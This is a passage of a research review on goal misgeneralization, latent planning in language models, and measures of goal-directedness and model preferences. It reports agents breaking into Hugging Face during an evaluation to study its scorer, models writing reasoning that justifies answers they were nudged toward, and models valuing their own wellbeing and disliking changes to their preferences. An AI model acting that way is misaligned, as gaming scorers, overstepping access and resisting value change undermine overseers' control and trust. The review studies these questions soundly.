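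The closest thing to an example of a learned planner with the wrong goal is a toy flight-booking assistant described by Shah and colleagues, which learned its goal from examples but used a search written by a programmer. Taufeeque and colleagues give the possibility of such a planner as a reason for studying the Sokoban network.

Researchers could try to fill the cell by training that design on levels where every target is next to the right-hand wall, then moving the targets elsewhere and inspecting the path channels. If the channels showed routes taking boxes to the right-hand wall, and the network replaced those routes when they were blocked, that would be good evidence of a learned planner with an unintended goal. If the network instead planned routes to the real targets, the experiment would show that planning can coexist with the intended goal even when training leaves a plausible alternative.

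Until someone does this, the case for expecting planners to have unintended goals is an argument from three premises: many objectives fit the training data, training favours simple or easily reached ones, and a planner in a new situation competently pursues whichever objective it has.

### Many objectives fit the same training

The flight-booking assistant is the simplest illustration. Alice dislikes expensive flights, stops and night flights, and the assistant learns three weights from her past choices. It scores each flight as

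score = θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night

and books the one with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, which amounts to liking high prices and night flights.

| Past choice | Cost | Stops | Night flight | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list, chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First list | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
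| First list | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second list, chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second list | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second list | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights pick the flights Alice chose, because each time there was only one non-stop flight and it won. The two sets can disagree if the assistant is offered a non-stop daytime flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 9. Alice's weights score these −4 and −12, but the assistant's weights score them 4 and 11, so it books the night flight, which she would hate.

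*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the general case. If two objectives make the same policies optimal throughout training but differ sharply somewhere else, and training may return any capable agent that does well, then it may return one that pursues the wrong objective. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

One objection is that better training data removes the alternative goals. One more past choice, between a cheap and an expensive non-stop flight, would have corrected the assistant. The data also need not cover every case. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of CoinRun levels was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

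But someone has to know what to vary during training, or have an algorithm that can find it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" would have led to the same bookings until the pandemic began. Designers can deal with any alternative goal they think of, but training can never vary every feature of the world that happens to stay fixed, so it can still fit more than one goal.

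### Training favours simple or easily reached objectives

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or is denser, meaning the agent encounters it more often. Keys are an example, because an agent comes across them before it can open any chest.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent learned a simple policy first, moving up or left with equal probability. Next it headed reliably for the top-left region, taking the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

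One objection is that the agent in the same experiment eventually gave up the simple goal for the right one. Another is that the choice of proxy may be arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. They concluded that the agents preferred colour because they detected the object through one colour channel. Retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference.

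An arbitrary choice is still worrying, because if the goal depends on the seed, training doesn't reliably choose the intended one. More training doesn't always erase an early preference either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, most of them on two goals in turn. The first goal's features still attracted the agents after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't share them.

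Brown and Young then let the agents choose between pairs of objects, many of which they had never seen in training. They gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled its choices as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

so that a gap of 1 in the scores means choosing A about 73% of the time. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs that the researchers had held back. Preferences that nobody trained were therefore fairly consistent, and a simple model could predict them from an agent's training history. Shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result, so the favoured features depend on the details of the set-up.

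These agents came from one network design and one kind of maze, with a single seed each, so the experiment can't show how much the seed matters. Overall, the evidence supports a weaker premise than the usual one, namely that agents often learn an easy proxy first, and whether they move past it depends on how often it fails during training.

### A planner pursues its objective competently in new situations

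A planner works out what to do when it meets an unfamiliar position, so one with the wrong goal should still pursue that goal effectively. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with learned models of how the world changes and of reward, and points out that a better world model would normally reduce blunders. If the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make the policy plan more competently for the wrong goal.

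Learned planners often fail in new situations. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions, on changed versions of familiar tasks. A model trained on a task called Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T, even though the new task needed only familiar two-dimensional movements. Such failures occurred across several kinds of models and environments. The Sokoban network also failed on long corridors until researchers strengthened its weights.

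*AnyGoal* is weaker evidence than it looks because its tasks change the goal, whereas a planner with a misgeneralized goal only has to pursue the same goal in a new setting. For example, a mouse that learned to seek the corner where the cheese used to be can still find that corner after the cheese moves.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a harder case. Its agent had to stay on a road, using a programmed planner and a reward model learned from human preferences. The reward model most likely came to treat grey as road and green as grass. When both colours changed, the reward model couldn't reliably guide any plan, so relying on this unintended cue made the agent incompetent.

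The premise therefore holds when the cue the planner relies on is still present after the change. Every maze has a top-right corner and every flight has a price, so a planner can still pursue a goal defined by either one. A planner whose goal depends on a particular shade of grey may have no usable goal after the change, in which case it would do far less damage than a planner with a bad goal.

### Whether planning makes unintended goals likelier or more harmful

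Planning probably makes an unintended goal more harmful. The agent that followed the wrong partner did worse than random movement, even without evidence that it planned, while the agent with the upside-down view only got stuck. The first agent did worse because it was still competent, and planning can keep an agent competent in situations its learned habits don't cover. This support is indirect, since nobody has compared a planner and a non-planner with the same wrong goal.

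There is no comparable evidence that planning makes training more likely to settle on a wrong goal. Classifiers and agents with no known planning readily acquire unintended goals, and the most important factors seem to be which alternatives the training data leaves open and which features the network learns first. Planning could even help. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that set themselves intermediate targets, and argues that an estimator which rejects bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization. However, rejecting bad intermediate targets would not correct a final goal that was wrong from the start.

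Planning can still make goal misgeneralization more common, even if training produces wrong goals no more often. Some systems with a wrong goal would fail in a new situation, which would count as incompetence, but if they could plan well they would reach the wrong goal instead.

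## Planning in language models toward goals given in the prompt

The Sokoban, maze and chess networks each learned one game, and training fixed what counted as success. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it then uses the same weights to write poems, fix programs and find routes through mazes drawn in letters and symbols. A user or a program usually gives it a goal in a text prompt.

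A goal given in the prompt can differ from the base objective without anything having gone wrong. Training scored the model on predicting text and then, in most cases, on giving answers that people or automatic checks preferred, not on reaching the square marked G in one particular maze. Claim 7 is a worry only for goals that don't come from the prompt. Planning toward a prompt's goal can be used to test claims 3 to 5: whether the model compares alternatives, whether its goal is separable from its planner, and whether the same planner is used for other goals.

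A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run from its first layer to its last. It adds the token to the text and runs again. Through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, later passes can use the activations from earlier ones. A plan that forms at one token can therefore shape later tokens without appearing in the text. Researchers call this *latent* or *implicit* planning. Models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

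### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to meet a condition set much earlier. A model could write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write toward it. Researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

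A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found evidence that the model plans rhymes in advance. The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to re-express the model's activations as 30 million *features*. Most features are inactive on any given text, and each tends to respond to one recognisable concept. When the prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

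Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "a powerful habit" instead. Suppressing both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature from another poem made the model likely to end the line on "green". This worked at no token in the prompt except the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme. They promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like", and suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison.

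In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The new lines often made sense but stopped rhyming. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and after the injection the second line ended in "verdant green".

The study found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The study also covered a single closed model, so other researchers couldn't repeat it directly.

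### Representing a future word and writing toward it

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits latent planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

The second condition excludes cases that only look like planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin before it writes "is". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't help produce it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires the early representation to influence all the tokens leading up to the planned one.

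Hanna and Ameisen tested open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the next word, "accountant". All the models were good at producing "a", the more common article, but only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" where it was needed. The two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar task with numbers, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

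Features for "accountant" were active in the larger models before they chose the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the features by five made the models much better on examples they had failed, including the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which apparently have the mechanism but activate it too weakly.

On couplets, by contrast, the same models usually started the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that mark the approach of a line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. When the researchers swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Although this shows forward planning, the models did hardly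 any backward planning, because the words they wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach.

### How widespread the planning is

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more generous conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token. When that token was the last word of the first line, the rhyme shifted in every model. In a couplet about a bird's wing, for example, Gemma2 9B's ending changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that starts at 1 billion parameters.

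Steering at the last word of the first line doesn't by itself show that the model plans its rhyme in advance. A model that improvises, and looks back at the first line's sound only when it needs a rhyme, would also rhyme with the altered sound. In that case, the edit would have changed the model's record of the first line, much as the edit to the maze network's cheese channel may have changed only the record of where the cheese was.

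Their better evidence comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. They took second lines the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had each model complete the line. With no rhyme to match, every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the lines had been leading toward their endings. Hanna and Ameisen's test may have missed this effect because they kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while they measured how well the context fitted it. Beating chance is a low bar, though, and the result allows for very weak planning in the smallest models.

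In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a plan at the newline before the second line, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had formed one. They trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word from a model's activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line.

Copying the newline's activations from a poem with a different rhyme into the run moved Gemma-3-27B's second line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this estimate rests on five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Patching five attention heads together along the path from the rhyme word to the newline recovered 90% of that effect. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme information was also present at the newline, but patching the newline did almost nothing because the model still read the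 rhyme from the last word of the first line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) applied the suppress-and-inject method to four even smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and steered at the newline while the model composed a whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't follow it. The intervention had a strong effect, but only on the next token.

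The search that found these features looked for ones that push the model toward saying a word, so it could have missed a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin therefore dropped the features and copied the model's entire state at the newline, at every layer, from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The rhyme shifted in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test. Jacopin interprets the result as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not as refuting it.

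| Study | Models | Where an edit changed the rhyme | Did the earlier words adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line, in larger models | Little |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word in all; newline mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, above chance |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70B | Last word in most; newline only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
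| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Only next to the rhyme word | No sign of it |

Two of the studies single out Gemma-3-27B by different methods, which makes that result fairly secure. Size helps but isn't the only factor, since a Llama model more than twice as large showed no sign of using the newline. These interventions are also sensitive to small choices. In one of Jacopin's set-ups, injecting a different feature changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline.

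### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied a task closer to Sokoban than rhyming is, since a rhyme's target is a single word. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through a square grid drawn as text, with one token per cell. The prompt explained the symbols and told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and output one move at a time.

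The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares per side, with wall density from 0 (an open field) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. They counted a move as optimal if it lay on a shortest path.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
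|---|---|---|---|
| Size 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| Size 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| Size 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| Size 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| Size 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | none wrong |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
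| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B made no wrong moves on open grids, but one in three of its moves in full mazes was wrong. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model showed no bias toward a particular corner, unlike the agent trained to find cheese in a maze.

The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones went toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

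Arghal and colleagues suggest that this comes from associations the model learned in training, for instance from games in which keys bring progress. The prompt could also explain it, since it described how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that followed this text too literally would go for the key. Running the same grids with a prompt that never mentions keys would help separate these explanations.

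### The decoded maps and plans

The last two columns of the table rely on maps of the grid that the researchers decoded from the model's activations. They took activations from the last tokens of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and trained a small network to predict whether each cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The network was right for about 70% of cells. On grids where it reached 75.7%, a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, reached 39.1%. The maps were coarse, with several cells around the goal marked as the goal, but the network's best guess was on average less than two squares away, even on the largest grids. It recovered walls poorly.

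On average across grid sizes, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the map decoded from it were accurate. The researchers attribute these failures to an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That interpretation needs caution, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so a move that is wrong on the real grid can be optimal on a slightly inaccurate map by chance. The decoded map also predicts the model's moves less accurately than the real grid does (82.5% compared with 86.9%, averaged over the five sizes). With up to ten candidate positions allowed for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to fit one of them.

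To look for plans, they trained another decoder to predict the next ten moves the model would make. The decoder output all ten at once, so it could not build a plausible route by continuing its own earlier guesses.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| First five moves all correct | 7.3% | lower |

Random guessing would predict all five moves correctly about 0.1% of the time. But routes often run straight, so a decoder that predicted the first move and repeated it would also beat random guessing. The result is decent evidence that the activations carry some information about later moves, but weak evidence that they encode a detailed route.

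After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became much easier to decode. The plan decoder improved for up to four moves but got worse beyond that. The model seems to shift from roughly representing the whole grid to choosing its next step.

These findings show that the information is present, but as the Qwen3 and Llama results on rhyme showed, a model may not use it. The researchers also intervened by patching in activations from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal moved. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's action in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer.

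Replacing the activations at every layer for the grid tokens with those from another run is close to rewriting the grid in the prompt, so it doesn't locate a goal inside the model. Replacing them at every layer just before the answer may only swap in a move that the other run had already chosen. The evidence for Claim 2, that the represented plan drives behaviour, is therefore much stronger in the Sokoban network than it is here.

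### Comparing, separating and retargeting

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate rhymes active at the newline, and suppressing one led it to use the other. This satisfies part of claim 3, since the model had rival candidates and something selected between them, but nobody has shown what. The model may simply have used the candidate with the stronger activation, as in the Sokoban network. The grid-world study didn't look for alternative routes inside the model.

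The evidence on claim 4 is better than for any of the game-playing networks. In the rhyme experiments, researchers replaced one planned word and the model wrote a new line that led to the replacement. Nobody has done the same with the Sokoban planner's targets. But the edit didn't change the user's goal of a rhyming couplet, which the model failed to meet when it ended the line on "green". The planned word is a subgoal, and the criterion "rabbit" met, that the word rhymes and makes sense, is still somewhere in the rest of the network.

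Claim 5 looks almost trivially true, because the prompt retargets the model. GPT-OSS-20B goes somewhere else if the G is moved, and goes to the key first if a locked door is in the way. A language model that reasons in writing comes much closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search than a network that only plays chess does. On this reading, language models already have the kind of search that safety researchers expected, and anyone can direct it by writing a prompt.

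Evidence from inside language models gives less support to the view that they have one general search that can take any goal. A model could also serve many goals by having thousands of separate skills that the prompt selects among. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the planning abilities they found are piecemeal, since a model may plan for "a" and "an" but not for couplets if the first matters more to its training score. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the steering effect in rhyming but contributed little to answering questions. Both results are about short-range planning in models of modest size, and a single general search might still appear in larger models or in the reasoning they write out.

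Even a fully general search wouldn't give a language model a mesa-objective of the worrying kind. The model represents a goal from the prompt while it works, so under a strict reading of the 2019 definition, that goal could count as a mesa-objective while the prompt lasts. But the user wrote the goal, and the next prompt replaces it. Shah's question about where such a system's mesa-objective would be has no obvious answer here. On present evidence, it is better to describe the model as planning without a mesa-objective of its own.

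The model's attraction to the key is the one grid-world result that might count against the view that its goals come from the prompt. If that attraction does come from training, the model brought a small preference to a task that gave it no reason for one, much as a route planner might favour motorways on every trip. Testing whether language models carry anything more substantial from one prompt to the next, such as a standing goal, would take different experiments.

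### Plans in activations and plans in writing

Researchers have found only short latent plans. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme was about eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. The grid-world decoder could predict at most about five moves ahead, and only in one run in fourteen. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning several tokens ahead as rare, even in Qwen-3 14B.

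A model's architecture also limits its planning, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can do only so much step-by-step computation before each token. Maar and colleagues mention a sceptical argument that a system which takes constant time per token can't do principled reasoning on its own. They reply that it could still plan in simpler, heuristic ways, as people do when they speak. Writing out its reasoning removes this limit, because each written step becomes input for the next pass, and the model can note a dead end, go back and try something else. On large, dense grids, GPT-OSS-20B wrote so much reasoning that it failed to finish within 10,000 tokens, and the researchers had to set its reasoning effort to low.

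The tasks that models now complete, such as programming jobs with many files and rounds of testing, run to thousands of tokens, and much of the information the models need arrives partway through. Models must therefore do most of their planning for these tasks in writing. Latent planning helps at each step by choosing what to write next, and sometimes what to write a phrase or a line ahead. The studies above cover mostly small open models, so larger ones may hold longer plans in their activations, but holding a plan for a whole afternoon's work would take an enormous increase in this ability.

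A model's written reasoning is one place to look for search and goals. When a model lists three approaches and gives its reasons for choosing one, the text shows that claim 3 is true of the whole system. The criterion is often in the text too, so finding it doesn't require a transcoder. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases, a latent commitment to the answer came first, and the written argument followed from it.

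Hanna and Ameisen raise the same concern about scheming, meaning the pursuit of secret goals. Researchers have detected scheming by reading models' chains of thought, which would fail if the planning happened only in the activations. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex latent planning in Qwen-3, though it increased with model size. They also suspect that ordinary pretraining gives models little reason to plan, because the training text always supplies the correct previous word, even where the model would have written "a" and ruled out the right next word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own earlier words, which may encourage latent planning more strongly, but their experiments don't test this.

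## Whether language models have goals that persist across tasks

A standing goal is one that a system carries from task to task instead of taking it from its input. In a language model, such a goal would have to be in the weights, because every conversation starts from the same weights. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also get a goal from its notes, but those notes are input, much like a prompt.

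### What would show a standing goal

If a model had acquired the aim of making people depend on it, that aim should show up in unrelated requests. The model might leave a cooking question half answered so that the user comes back, and write code that only it can easily maintain. One odd answer would be weak evidence of such an aim, because something in that prompt could have caused it.

To count as having a persistent goal, a model should also give something up for it. A model that always writes in neat paragraphs has a habit that persists across prompts, but it gives up nothing to keep that habit. If a model gives a worse answer than it could have, in whatever way serves its aim in that situation, it is more plausibly pursuing a goal.

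Finally, an internal representation should cause the behaviour, so that changing it changes what the model does in all of those settings at once. Otherwise, many unrelated habits could be mistaken for one goal.

A goal that persists across tasks is not necessarily bad. For example, a model that tries to help in every conversation may well have a persistent goal that its developers wanted.

### Measures of goal-directedness

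The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal-based prediction assumes that the system pursues the goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible.

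Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction also gives 80%, and the score is

MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. In a small grid world with a cliff, the score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the target area grew, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

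One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. A system with a distant goal should therefore also look goal-directed in the short term, but we can't tell from this alone whether it wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

The main weakness of MEG is that someone has to choose which variables the goal might concern. If those variables are the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because it can be described as wanting to take exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. If the chosen variables leave out what a system really aims at, its score can be misleadingly low. The method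 can search over many possible goals for the chosen variables, but an unsuspected standing goal could easily concern other variables.

MEG also can't tell a system that isn't trying from one that is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

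GD = (R − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

Here R is the model's average score, R_random is the score from random choices, and R_capable is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose random choices give a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would give one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model with weak abilities still scores 1 if it uses them fully.

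The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on stacking simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error. The researchers estimated R_capable by testing the parts of each task separately, such as measuring a single block, and simulating how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task.

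Most models were not fully goal-directed, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that something about each model does persist.

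A model's level of effort persists across these tasks, whatever the goal. Everitt and colleagues specified every goal in the prompt and say they didn't measure goals the models may have acquired in training, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly. Such a preference could explain why the models stopped measuring early, in which case the test would count a persistent goal as a lack of goal-directedness.

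The score also depends on dividing each task correctly into parts, and on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. Arghal and colleagues, who added probes to their behavioural tests in a grid world, also studied only a goal given in the prompt.

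### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can learn about an agent's future choices by watching it. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease and knows exactly how well each works on its current patients. It then has to treat patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at an improved level. The observer knows that the AI's goal is the best average outcome, but doesn't know its beliefs about how blood pressure, treatment and disease are connected.

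Bellot and colleagues write down two possible internal models for this AI. Working through their equations gives these rates of good outcomes:

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, according to either internal model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to internal model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to internal model 2 | 80% | 40% |

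Both internal models fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead the AI to opposite choices for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition for when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, this is easier the more often the new circumstances occurred in the old data.

The theorem assumes that the AI chooses the best action according to a consistent model of the world, which language models may not do. But the uncertainty in the example remains even though the observer knows the goal. If the goal is also unknown, more explanations fit the AI's behavior. For example, the CoinRun agent's behavior in training was consistent with both "get the coin" and "run to the end".

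In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That aim could have come from the task, since any scored test gives an agent a reason to study the scorer. The agents could also care about scoring well in everything they do, because training rewarded it. Both explanations fit what the agents did, so telling them apart would require observing the same models on unrelated tasks, including some that nobody scores.

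In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. Researchers can test some of these descriptions, but a more detailed one always remains untested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a model of goals fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

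They also doubt that examining a system's internals helps identify its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

This experiment is weak evidence about language models. Its two tasks were sorting points drawn from different distributions, which hardly counts as having a goal, and reading raw weights is much harder than reading activations. The argument about descriptions is stronger, but it also applies to people. A doctor can find out whether a patient's craving persists and what the patient gives up for it without being able to say exactly which description of the craving is true.

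### Consistent preferences

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of descriptions to 23 models and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

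They then fitted a utility, a number for how much a model values an outcome, to each model's choices. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

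The formula would fit arbitrary answers badly, but its fit improved as models got larger. The largest models gave circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in less than 1% of triples, compared with the quarter expected from coin flips. Linear probes on the activations of larger models could predict an outcome's utility nearly as well as the formula could. When answering in their own words, for example about which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

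No developer would have chosen some of the preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also disliked futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and disliked larger reversals more. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have "already emerged in AIs", though they add that the last result doesn't mean current models resist changes to their values.

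If these utilities worked as goals, they would persist across tasks, because nothing in the prompt supplies them. Critics have questioned whether the results would hold under a different method. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested surveys of models' cultural values, which assume that the measured values belong to the model and don't come from how researchers designed the questions. They found that the answers varied considerably with the format of the question.

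Two other studies found inconsistencies between different ways of asking:

- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they bear only indirectly on the models' own.
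- *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described what the models went on to do substantially better than the preferences they stated.

The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found seems real within their format. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models with outcomes from four areas, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

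### Whether the preferences motivate anything

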